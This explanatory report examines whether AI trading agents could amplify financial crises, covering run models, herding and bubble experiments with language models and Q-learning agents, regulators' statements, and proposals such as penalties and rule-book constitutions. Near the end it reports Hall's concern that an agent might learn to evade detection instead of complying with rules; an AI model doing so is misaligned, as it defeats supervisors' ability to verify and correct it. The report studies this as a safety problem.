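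The week's price movements support this explanation. The strategy lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday even though the overall market rose, so bad economic news is an unlikely cause. Prices largely recovered on Friday, which would be surprising if investors had learned something lasting about the companies. In a 2011 study of transaction records, Khandani and Lo found signs of a brief unwinding on 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August.

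This evidence is circumstantial because Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' own records, and they presented forced selling as a hypothesis. Forced selling still fits better than many models independently changing their forecasts, because independent changes would not readily explain the quick rebound.

Falling returns may also help explain why the funds had become fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return before borrowing fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more money was invested in the same opportunities. A fund had to borrow more to maintain its returns. Competition could therefore have increased both the overlap between funds and their leverage, although each fund's borrowing made sense given its own target.

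### Run or stay

A quant fund losing money that Wednesday had to decide whether to keep or close its positions without knowing what the others would do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a mathematical model of this kind of decision to study AI. As in their earlier work, they assume that financial institutions pursue profit in calm markets but put survival first under stress.

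In the model, each investor chooses to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, the resilience of the financial system. If θ is 0.4, the system survives as long as fewer than 40% run. An investor who runs gets nothing. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. With invented values of £4 for c and £10 for b, the payoffs are:

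| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | £0 | £0 |
| Stay | gain of £6 | loss of £4 |

Staying is worthwhile if the chance of avoiding a crisis is above 40%. Selling is a strategic complement because each additional seller makes a crisis more likely, which makes staying less attractive to everyone else.

Investors don't know θ exactly, and each has a slightly different estimate. Consider an investor whose estimate is exactly on the borderline between running and staying. This investor can't tell whether the others are mostly more pessimistic or mostly more optimistic, and so treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ itself, and the expected profit from staying is θb − c. This is zero when

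θ* = c / b

A crisis occurs when resilience is below the threshold θ*, which is 0.4 in the example. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive if a third of investors left, but it fails because investors expect too many others to leave. Each investor is right to leave, given what the others are doing.

### How objectives and expected rescues move the threshold

The threshold depends on the objectives investors are given. It equals the possible loss from staying, divided by the sum of that loss and the possible gain, which is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4, in the example. If every firm's designers want a cautious AI and make it count losses double, the £4 loss weighs as much as £8, and the threshold rises to 8/(8 + 6), or about 0.57. A financial system with a resilience of 0.5 would survive under the original objective but collapse under the cautious one. This calculation applies the formula and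 is not one of Danielsson and Uthemann's results, but it shows how an objective that is prudent for each firm can make a crisis more likely when all of them adopt it.

Expected help from the authorities has the opposite effect. If a central bank lending facility limited the loss from staying to £2, the threshold would fall to 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that when it is known that a central bank will step in after a certain price fall, AI systems won't coordinate on strategies that make money only if prices fall further.

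Central banks often prefer to keep their plans vague, and their senior officials change. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an AI therefore can't learn from records of past crises how the authorities will respond to the next one. A system that wrongly expects no help may pull out of the market during a shock that the central bank was about to contain.

### What AI could change

Danielsson and Uthemann study three ways AI might alter this game. First, it may give investors more accurate private estimates of the system's resilience. This changes how many investors run on either side of the threshold, but not the threshold itself. In the table, the threshold stays at 0.4, and errors of every size up to the stated maximum are assumed to be equally likely.

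| Resilience of the system | Share who run, errors of up to 0.1 | Share who run, errors of up to 0.01 | Crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 65% | 100% | yes |
| 0.38 | 50% | 100% | yes |
| 0.42 | 30% | none | no |
| 0.45 | 15% | none | no |

With better information, nobody sells needlessly when the system can survive, but everybody sells when it can't. A small deterioration from 0.42 to 0.38 therefore takes the market from no selling to a full run.

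The second change is that AI systems may rely on the same information. Suppose everyone can see a public signal showing that resilience is 0.6. Each investor then does best by doing what they expect the others to do, so there is no crisis if they all expect the others to stay, and there is one if they all expect the others to run. Both outcomes are consistent with rational behaviour, so a rumour or a headline could determine which occurs. With accurate but separate estimates, everyone would have stayed, because 0.6 is above the threshold. For the general case, the paper relies on a 2002 result by the economist Christian Hellwig, who showed that this kind of uncertainty can arise when public information is precise enough relative to private information.

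The third change is speed. Suppose AI investors always succeed when they try to run, but human investors succeed only with probability p. If AI makes up a share μ of the market, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If p is 0.5 and c/b is still 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 when all investors are human, 0.3 when half are AI and 0.4 when all are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would survive in the all-human market but fail in the other two.

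Danielsson and Uthemann describe this as a race in which the first to sell get better prices and the last risk bankruptcy. That is plausible, but their formula doesn't quite capture it, because investors all decide once, at the same time, and the payoff from running is always zero. In the formula, greater speed means that more attempted sales succeed, so the market is safer when investors are slow, as humans are. The model also has no investors who buy when prices fall, so it can't show whether fast buyers would offset fast sellers.

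### Results and conjectures

The model contains no trained AI system or market data. Its results follow from assumptions about how AI differs from people, and Danielsson and Uthemann's predictions about real markets go well beyond the model.

| | Assumption about AI | Result in the model | Conjecture about real markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | More accurate private estimates | Same threshold, but either everyone runs or nobody does | Calmer ordinary days and worse extreme events |
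| Common information | More weight on signals that everyone sees | Both a run and calm may be possible at the same resilience | Firms adopt similar views of risk and sell together |
| Speed | More success in selling or withdrawing money | A higher threshold, so more shocks cause crises | Crises that took days or weeks take minutes or hours |

The first two assumptions have opposite effects. More accurate private estimates make a market less likely to have two possible outcomes, while more accurate public signals make this more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann expect public signals to become more important because AI systems share training data, designs and objectives, but they don't measure this.

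They also conjecture that trading halts may work less well against AI than against today's high-frequency programs, because a system that learns could anticipate a halt and move its trades to another market. This seems possible for an agent with access to several markets, but the model has only one market and no halts, so it provides no evidence on this point.

### What officials said in November 2026

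In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee judged that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". The report's summary links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks. The report's evidence of similar trading is about hedge funds, many of which use leverage to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts suggested that hedge funds had contributed to a rise in French yields by cutting their leverage. The effect on other markets, including gilts, was limited.

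The French episode fits the two-fund mechanism, but the committee did not attribute it to AI. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank had similarly warned in July that higher leverage and correlated positions based on price momentum could amplify a fall in shares.

According to press coverage, the committee warned that AI systems could strain liquidity even while working as intended. Business Quarter reports that the committee also feared firms and regulators would have less time to respond. The committee considered the use of such systems limited so far, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave them more authority.

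Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expressed concern in Milan on 16 November that many traders might use similar AI models and react to news at the same moment, causing large price swings (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). He said he was speaking for himself and that, as far as he knew, nobody yet used generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale.

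Barr's clearest example of sound objectives that combine badly was bank deposits. An AI agent might move a customer's money as soon as it finds a better interest rate or a sign that the bank is unstable, and he warned that the resulting bank runs could develop in minutes. Suppose a bank has enough cash to repay 15% of its deposits at once. If 1% of customers a day see a worrying report and move their money, the bank has about two weeks to raise more cash. If 20% of customers have agents that react to the report within a minute, the bank runs out of cash in that minute. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, and waiting would have put the owner's money at greater risk, at least where deposits are uninsured.

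According to TNOnline's *Fed*, he also warned that high hedge fund leverage could lead to rapid liquidations and cascading sales if investors lost confidence in AI companies. This more familiar danger would not require AI to do any trading.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* notes that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. We can infer little about synchronized trading from that figure, because CNA lists the worries as cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI profits. Official concern about AI agents selling together still rests mostly on theory and on experience with older systems. The Bank of England has begun to look for more direct evidence. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April it was using scenarios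 and simulations, with a focus on herding.

### Could AI make traders less alike?

AI could also make markets more stable by giving traders a wider range of information. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, said in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (2025) that generative AI in trading "could both increase and decrease financial stability". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* likewise said that AI could make markets more efficient but might also lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions.

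Using different signals can make it less likely that many funds wrongly sell at once. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to sell on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten funds sell on an average day, and the chance that 20 or more do so is only about 1 in 500. Other investors can easily buy what so few funds sell. If all 100 rely on the same signal, they all sell together on an average of one day in ten. Halving the signal's error rate would still leave a mass sale on one day in 20.

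AI could make investors' views more diverse. One fund might use a language model to read company filings in several languages, while another studies shipping records or card payments. By lowering the cost of analysis, AI could also let small firms form their own views instead of copying large ones. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that diverse views help to absorb shocks, because some investors buy while others sell. They also expect AI to stabilize markets after small disturbances. In some laboratory experiments, LLM agents have herded less than people.

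Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless expect AI to reduce diversity, because the most successful designs will probably spread, many firms buy data from the same few vendors, and regulation creates common data requirements. Only the largest banks can afford to build advanced systems, so mid-sized ones will tend to buy them from a few suppliers. A few AI model suppliers dominate in the British survey, which is consistent with this. But firms that use the same language model can still give it different data and objectives, so supplier concentration is only indirect evidence that they will trade alike.

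Funds that use separate models can still have the same holdings. The quant funds of 2007 closely guarded their methods, yet their losses suggest that many held the same long and short stock positions. Investors searching the same price history for profitable patterns are likely to find some of the same ones, and better search tools might increase the overlap.

Diverse information also helps less once limits start to force sales. Even if Fund A and Fund B had held opposite views of the bond's value, both would have had to sell it. Different information could have helped only earlier, by leading them to buy different bonds.

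## What happens in experiments when AI agents are given different objectives?

In a laboratory, researchers can give language models and learning agents a goal and some money, then record how they trade when prices move. The ideal experiment would change only the objective. Few published studies do exactly that, but several come close, and not all of their results support the idea that the objective determines how a system behaves.

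### A herding experiment with language models

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a herding experiment with language models in place of people. The original, from 2009, tested 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one at a time in random order, and each receives a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time. A computerized market maker changes the price after each trade. In every round, each trader states what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one, which shows whether the signal affects its decision. When most earlier traders have sold, a trader that would sell after either signal is herding, and one that would buy after either signal is a contrarian. When the price is falling, the herding trader transmits the shock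 and the contrarian absorbs it.

The experiment has two main versions. In one, the market maker knows that the traders have real information, so it cuts the price sharply after each sale. In the other, the traders know that the news is real, but the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of any news, so it barely moves the price. The table applies the study's formulas to the position after two sales.

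| | Price after two sales | Value to a trader with a good signal | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker knows there is news | 15.5 | 30 | 7 | Follow the signal |
| Market maker doubts there is news | 42 | 31 | 8 | Sell after either signal |

In the second version, two earlier sales outweigh one good signal, and the price reflects very little of the information from those sales. A trader who wants to make money should therefore sell even after receiving a good signal.

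Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played four sessions of eight rounds, and the results in the table are averages across the four sessions.

| Decision | Professionals, known news | Models, known news | Professionals, doubted news | Models, doubted news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
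| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Makes the same trade after either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | none |
| Doesn't trade after either signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | none |
| Trades against both signals | 3% | none | under 1% | none |

The models never herded. All of the 9% in the third row was contrarian trading. The professionals made both herding and contrarian trades, though Hansen and Lee could not calculate the exact split. When the market maker knew there was news, the professionals, too, made more contrarian trades than herding trades.

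Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to follow one's own signal, and conclude that AI might reduce bubbles caused by herding. The label is misleading for the second version, where herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models did not herd in any of those cases.

The models' written explanations show why. In nearly two-thirds of them, the model valued the asset from its private signal alone and ignored what earlier trades had revealed. In one session, after the price had fallen to 15.52, two agents chose to buy despite a bad signal. One reasoned that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, but a trader who learned from the earlier sales would have valued it at about 7. These agents absorbed the selling only because they overlooked bad news, and they would have lost about 8 per unit on average. A firm that noticed such losses would probably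 correct the model.

The models behind these averages also differed widely. When the market maker knew there was news, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 did so in 37%.

### Telling the models how to make money

Hansen and Lee expected financial firms to make such a correction, so they ran another version to imitate it. They describe this version as guiding the agents towards profit-maximizing decisions, but they went beyond giving the model a goal by telling it in the prompt whenever herding was the most profitable choice.

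With this advice, the models herded in 47% of decisions when the market maker doubted the news. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 each herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none. Even though the prompt contained the answer, the models as a group did not herd in many of the cases where they could have, and they sometimes bought or sold regardless of their signal when there was no herd to follow.

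This experiment shows that most of these models will herd when told that herding is profitable. It doesn't show that a profit objective alone makes them herd, because the prompt gave them both the objective and herding as the way to achieve it. Two other variations come closer to changing only the objective, and neither had much effect.

In one variation, Hansen and Lee assigned the models different characters. A "professional trader" maximized profits for its firm, a "rational agent" used all available information to maximize its payoff, and a "human" felt greed and fear. All of them traded much like the original agents, and their explanations did not reflect the assigned character. In the other variation, the researchers changed the value of the experiment's currency. The models behaved much the same whether each unit was worthless or worth a million pounds.

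Hansen and Lee argue that a monetary reward has little effect on language models because developers train them to give users accurate and helpful answers. A simpler explanation is that the added sentence about maximizing profit may have told the models nothing new, since the original instructions already explained how traders made and lost money. Either way, the models in this experiment responded much more to advice about how to act than to a stated objective.

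The models also responded to the colors of the signals, which should not have mattered. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, reversing the usual convention in Western finance, about a quarter of all decisions went against both signals. Claude 3.5 accounted for nearly all of these errors because it got every decision wrong. Llama 3 sometimes bought after a green signal even though the instructions said that green was bad. This could be a weakness in a crisis, when a familiar indicator may change meaning. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected.

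The experiment uses a very simplified market. Each agent trades one unit once and has no debts, loss limit or position from earlier rounds, so nothing can force it to sell. The human results come from only four groups of eight people. Four sessions with copies of one model are closer to repeated measurements of a single trader than to a sample of many traders.

### One goal, two kinds of investor

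In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues kept the goal the same and changed the type of AI. They compared language models with Q-learning agents, the kind that Dou and colleagues used to study collusion. Both played mutual fund investors who had to decide whether to stay invested or redeem their shares, meaning sell them back to the fund.

*Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) describes a game in which investors can redeem from a fund for a certain but smaller payoff, or stay for one that may be larger later. The value of staying depends partly on the economy and partly on how many other investors redeem. The game therefore has two thresholds for economic conditions. Below the lower one, the fund is insolvent whatever investors do, and above the upper one, it can survive even if everybody redeems.

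In an example with invented figures that produce the same structure, a fund has ten investors, each of whom can redeem for £90 today. To raise cash, the fund has to sell assets at three-quarters of what they will later be worth.

| Later value of the assets, per investor | Payoff from staying if nobody redeems | Payoff from staying if the other nine redeem | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £80 | nothing | Redeem |
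| £100 | £100 | nothing | Do what the others do |
| £120 | £120 | £120 | Stay |

The thresholds here are £90 and £120. At £100, the fund could raise only £750 by selling everything, but nine redeeming investors would claim £810. Staying then makes sense only if enough others stay, as in the theory of runs that Danielsson and Uthemann applied to AI.

The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the study by its four researchers, reports that all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the economy was strong enough to make redemption pointless, while the language models never did. Between the thresholds, some language models redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had received the same instructions.

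### Why the Q-learning investors ran

The Q-learning investors' mistake came from the way they learned. Besides the danger that others will redeem, the fund can default because of bad economic conditions, and investors who stayed then receive nothing. After each round, a Q-learning agent in a game like this adjusts the score it keeps for the action it chose:

new score = old score + α × (payoff − old score)

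where α, the learning rate, determines how much one experience counts.

Suppose staying in the fund pays £120 in 95% of rounds and nothing in the other 5%, an average of £114, while redeeming pays £90. An agent with a learning rate of 0.3 has correctly scored staying at £114 when the fund defaults. The default lowers that score to about £80, so the agent switches to redeeming. One successful round of staying would raise the score to about £92 and correct the mistake, but the agent updates only the score of the action it takes, and it now has little reason to stay.

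Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A similar flaw raised the profits of Dou and colleagues' agents, but this one left investors in the redemption game worse off because they all gave up the larger payoff from staying.

The effect can also spread from one agent to another. If several agents have learned to redeem and the economy is between the two thresholds, an agent that tries staying again is likely to receive nothing, which confirms its low score for staying. Agents that learn from bad outcomes can therefore cause a run without any worrying news.

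The language models did not learn from repeated payoffs, so they did not learn to redeem in response to the risk of default. Their explanations consisted mostly of expected-value calculations and showed no aversion to risk, even though the prompt had not told them to ignore risk. Their difficulty was predicting each other. Between the thresholds, economic theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone redeeming, and the prompt gave no reason to expect one over the other. Some models guessed that the others would stay and some that they would redeem. As the economy improved, more of them expected the others to stay.

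Anand and colleagues then gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. The language models formed more similar beliefs and took the same action, as theory predicts. The Q-learning investors hardly responded. More agreement makes language models easier to predict, but in bad conditions they may all leave.

The study is strong evidence that what a system does under stress depends on more than its objective. Both kinds of investor had the same payoffs and the same choice, but in a healthy economy one kind redeemed while the other stayed invested. The result applies to particular designs, however. A Q-learning agent with a lower learning rate, or one that experimented more often, might recover from early defaults. Designers could also let the agent learn, after redeeming, what it would have earned by staying, which would remove much of the effect.

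Whether a learning system is too timid or too bold in a crisis may depend on how many crises its training data included, even if its reward stays the same. An agent trained only on calm historical data, for example, can be too bold.

### Bubbles in markets of language models

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created a market where agents can build up positions over many rounds and their own orders set the price. Neither of the two experiments above has both features. In the basic version, 20 copies of one language model trade shares with each other for 20 periods, after three practice periods. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares.

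Cash earns 5% interest per period, and each share pays an average dividend of 0.7. A share is therefore worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, and all shares are bought back at that price at the end of the experiment. The prompt states this value, instructs every agent to be rational, and defines each agent's "sole objective" as maximizing its final wealth.

Fourteen models given the same objective, instructions and market produced very different prices. The table shows the typical gap between the price and the true value, which was 14, for nine of the models. This gap is the square root of the study's average squared error.

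| Model used by all 20 traders | Typical gap between price and value |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | under 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

The two Llama models are the same size and come from the same developer, yet a firm that switched from one to the other while keeping the same prompt would have gone from the worst mispricing in the experiment to almost none. Newer models did not always do better, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5.

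On average across the models, prices rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. The agents tended to expect recent price changes to continue. Ouyang and Sui estimated that a 10% rise in the latest period increased the agents' forecast return over the next ten periods by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Their estimate is symmetric, so a 10% fall would lower the forecast by the same amount. Agents that forecast lower returns were less likely to buy, and the agents' trades followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do.

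Another habit would instead dampen a fall in prices. Like many people, the agents were less willing to sell shares that had lost value since they bought them than shares that had gained value. But the effect was small, changing the chance that an agent was a net seller by only about two to five percentage points.

When prices were above 14, the agents' notes more often described a plan to sell later to somebody who would pay more. This is consistent with their instruction to maximize final wealth, which doesn't require them to trade towards the true value. An agent can profit by buying an overpriced share if it correctly expects to resell it at a higher price.

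### Can a prompt shrink a bubble?

Ouyang and Sui also varied how they prompted the agents to think, without changing the agents' objective. For each of 20 habits of thought, they used one prompt to encourage every agent in the market to adopt it and another to discourage it.

The numbers in the table's four examples appear to be average market prices, since they are close to the share's value of 14 and the same benchmark of 17.0 applies to every habit. The paper discusses them as scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1.

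| Habit | Result if the prompt encourages it | Result if the prompt discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Riding a bubble to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.1 | 16.8 |

If the numbers are prices, telling the agents to ride the bubble raised the average overpricing from about 3 to 8, and discouraging them from doing so halved it. Fewer than half of the 20 discouraging prompts had a statistically significant effect, and the one that discouraged following the crowd did not.

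The last row is relevant because designers often penalize losses in an agent's reward. Encouraging a fear of losses almost eliminated the overpricing, probably because the agents became less willing to pay more than 14. But it might also make agents sell faster once prices start to fall. An average over 20 periods can't show this, and the study does not report how the prompts affected the speed or depth of falls.

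The experiment's market also makes a severe crash unlikely. Agents can't borrow or bet on a fall, and they all know that the experiment will redeem each share for 14 at the end. An agent that holds its shares until then will always get that price, so it never faces the problem of an arbitrageur who runs out of money before prices recover.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) uses prompts to give models more specific roles in a simulated stock market. They act as value investors, market makers, or momentum traders, who follow price trends. The models kept to their assigned strategies, and the market had both bubbles and periods when prices reacted too slowly to news. Lopez-Lira also warns that similar prompts could make many agents trade alike.

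These roles clearly affect whether agents buy or sell. If a share falls below its value, the value investors buy and the momentum traders sell. This is not very surprising, because the prompt specifies the strategy almost as completely as a fixed rule would. Similarly, Aldridge's herd-followers were rewarded directly for following the last price move. An instruction to "maximize final wealth" leaves the strategy open, and there the choice of model made an enormous difference.

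By contrast, Henning and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that language models in a similar market tended to price assets close to their true value. Hansen and Lee cite this as further evidence that AI could reduce bubbles. The finding is compatible with Ouyang and Sui's results, because several of their models also priced shares almost perfectly. But a regulator who had tested only those models would have concluded that language models don't create bubbles.

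Mixing models did not reliably reduce mispricing. Ouyang and Sui ran markets in which two models supplied 12 traders each. Pairing GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3 produced much smaller pricing errors than GPT-4o Mini did alone. In some other pairings, prices were about as far from the true value as in a market made up of only the worse model. A few sensible traders may not be able to keep the price down if the others keep buying.

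### What AI-driven funds did in March 2020

There is much less evidence from real funds. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose their investments. It found that these funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed fund took more than a year. Some of the AI-driven funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, and the IMF saw this as a sign that such funds might sell together under stress.

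This evidence is useful because it comes from trading with real money during a crisis, but it doesn't show that the funds' objectives caused the trading, or even that the funds made the fall worse. Turnover measures how much a fund trades, regardless of whether it is buying or selling. A fund that sells £50m of airline shares and buys £50m of supermarket shares has high turnover but zero net demand for shares. Share prices also fell and began to recover within the same month, so a fund could have sold during the fall, bought during the recovery, or both.

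Even if the funds were net sellers, they could have sold for several reasons. Their models might have predicted lower returns, or a volatility limit might have required smaller positions. Investors might also have withdrawn money, which would have forced almost any fund to reduce its holdings. In addition, there were few AI-driven funds, and they differed from ordinary ones in size, strategy and the shares they held.

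Isolating the effect of the objective would require funds with the same model and similar holdings but different objectives, and records of what each bought and sold during the market fall. Comparing AI-driven funds with other funds doesn't isolate it, because the two groups also differ in technology and probably in strategy. The funds of March 2020 also predate current LLM agents, so their trading is poor evidence of how such agents would behave.

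### How much do small games reveal about real markets?

The biggest difference between these experiments and the crises in earlier sections is that the experiments had no forced selling. The pension funds of 2022 and the carry traders of 2024 sold largely because lenders demanded collateral, but none of the language models faced a margin call or a leverage cap. The results therefore cover only voluntary trades, and a model that bought in an experiment might still have to sell in a real market.

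A new central bank project may narrow this gap. *Project Logos*, which the BIS launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will have LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated financial market. It will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules and examine how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. A BIS poster on the project also lists tests of whether the agents amplify stress, what makes them act alike and how interventions change their behaviour.

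The project could compare a fixed rule with a language model given the same portfolio and the same limit, a comparison missing from the evidence so far. The BIS plans to publish a working prototype and a report, but no results appear to be out yet. At the end of August its website still listed the project as ongoing.

Another limitation is the age of the models. Developers have since replaced those in the herding experiment with more capable ones, and most of those in the bubble experiment are no longer recent. More capable models might avoid some of the problems. Claude 3.7 ignored the misleading colours that confused Claude 3.5, and Ouyang and Sui cite work by Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning effort reduced speculation but did not eliminate it.

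*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) suggests that more capable models may also create a new problem. In its simulated markets, when one language model failed to correct a wrong price, others often failed at the same time, and this tendency was stronger among more capable models. But prices also moved closer to the true value as language models made up more of the market, whichever model family was used. The title therefore emphasizes the worse half of the results. More capable models might keep prices accurate most of the time but still leave few buyers when they all misjudge a fall.

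The experiments' relevance also depends on who uses such models. Ouyang and Sui note that commercial trading systems often rely on reinforcement learning or specially trained models, so experiments with ordinary models and short prompts may reveal more about advice to households than about trading systems. Many households could be seeking such advice. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money. Of those who used AI, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations. Most households have no margin calls to meet, so the experiments are more realistic for them than for a hedge fund, but many households could receive similar advice on the same day.

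The exact percentages from these games are unlikely to apply to real markets, because they changed so much from one model to the next. The weak link between an agent's stated goal and its behaviour is more likely to apply, since it appeared in three quite different designs. A bank that knows only that its customers' agents "maximize returns" can't tell whether they would keep money in a falling fund or withdraw it.

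## Can objectives and market rules be designed so that these systems absorb shocks?

If a goal such as "maximize returns" doesn't determine what an agent will do in a falling market, a designer who wants the agent to absorb shocks has to add to the goal or restrict the agent in some other way. Regulators can also change the limits on firms, the market's rules and what supervisors check. Most measures already in force were written for banks, clearing houses and fixed-rule trading programs.

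| Where the measure acts | In force | Only proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the trading system | Expected shortfall in bank capital rules, in some countries | Penalties for harm to others, training in simulated markets that react, rule books built into training |
| Limits on borrowing and collateral | Capital rules based on past stress, countercyclical buffers, EU margin tools | Leverage limits that respond less to volatility |
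| The market | Quoting duties, rebates, circuit breakers, central-bank lending | Rebates large enough to keep market makers buying in a crash |
| Supervision | EU rules on testing algorithms and on kill switches within firms | Public aims in agents' objectives, market-wide kill switches for AI, the Financial Stability Board's practices |

### Charging an agent for the harm its sales cause

Suppose an agent holds £150m of shares and expects their price to fall by a fraction g. It can sell x million pounds' worth, and each £1m it sells lowers the price by a fraction λ. A designer could score its choice as

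score = gx − ½λx² − pHλx

The first term is the loss the agent avoids by selling. The second is the cost of its own price impact, since it sells at prices that are on average ½λx lower. The third is a penalty for the losses it causes other firms. H is the value, in millions, of the same shares that leveraged firms hold, and p is the charge for each £1 those firms lose. The score is highest when

x = g/λ − pH

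In the table, H is £1bn and the agent pays 3 pence for each £1 that others lose.

| | Deep market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall for each £1m sold | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Further fall the agent expects | 1% | 3% |
| Sales if the score ignores price impact | £150m | £150m |
| Sales if the agent pays for its own impact | £100m | £60m |
| Sales if it also pays the penalty | £70m | £30m |

In the thin market, the penalty halves the agent's sales, which then lower the price by 1.5% instead of 3%. The other firms lose £15m instead of £30m.

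A profit-seeking firm has good reason to include the second term, because an agent that ignores its own impact trades too much. But the penalty in the third term lowers the firm's expected gain in the thin market from £900,000 to £675,000, and the benefit goes to others. The firm also loses if a competitor without the penalty sells £60m, because the price then falls by another 3%, which takes a further £900,000 off the £30m of shares the firm held back. Investors who see these lower returns might well move their money to the competitor.

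A regulator would therefore have to impose the penalty on everyone, much like a tax on pollution. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a related tax on banks, based on how short of capital each bank would be when the whole banking system was short. No major regulator requires trading agents to include such a penalty in their objectives.

The penalty would be difficult to set. Whoever buys the shares gains from a lower price, so the penalty should cover only the extra damage that occurs when losses force other firms to sell or fail. Nobody can measure that damage accurately in advance. H would also be an estimate, because leveraged firms keep their holdings secret. An agent penalized for selling shares might sell index futures instead, which can push share prices down just as much. If the bad news is true, the penalty also delays a fall in price that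 ought to happen.

### Training in a market that reacts

In his 2024 speech, Hall recommended testing trading agents in a "sandbox", a simulated market with other agents. If an agent's sales push simulated funds over their leverage caps, those funds also sell, the price falls further and the agent earns less.

Suppose that in the thin market above, forced selling by others doubles every price fall. Each £1m of the agent's sales then lowers the price by 0.1%, and the best amount for it to sell falls from £60m to £30m. This is the same amount it sold under the penalty, although its objective includes only its own profit.

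This works only if the other funds react while the agent is still selling. If they react an hour later, the agent can avoid the extra fall by selling its £60m at once, and training may only teach it to sell faster. Hall cites a warning from a Berkeley research centre that agents trained together may amplify each other's behaviour. Agents can also influence what other agents learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. An agent that passed its tests might therefore trade differently after some months among real competitors.

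The simulated market also has to resemble the real one in a crisis, when designers know least about how other traders will behave. Even so, a simulator whose prices react to trades is still better than recorded prices.

### Building the rule book into the agent

Hall's most specific proposal drew on a method the AI company Anthropic described in 2022, in which a neural network judges its own output against written principles, called a constitution, and learns from those judgments. Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require a trading agent's constitution to include their rule books. He was not sure a new requirement was necessary, because managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. He also expected that each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model.

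The method has an advantage over tuning an agent with human feedback because a supervisor can read the constitution, although reading it doesn't prove that the agent follows it. In tuning with human feedback, people repeatedly choose between two possible actions, and Hall points out that this produces a reward function nobody knows.

Hall himself raised two doubts. A network that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so managers would have to keep reinforcing the rules. An agent might also learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to comply. Hall wanted tests that could distinguish compliance from evasion, but described this as an unsolved problem for AI safety in general.

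Rules against market abuse forbid manipulating prices, so they could restrain an agent like Hall's Flo that deepens a fall to profit from it. But they don't stop a fund from selling because it has reached its leverage cap or expects lower prices, so even perfect compliance would leave most of the selling described in earlier sections unchanged.

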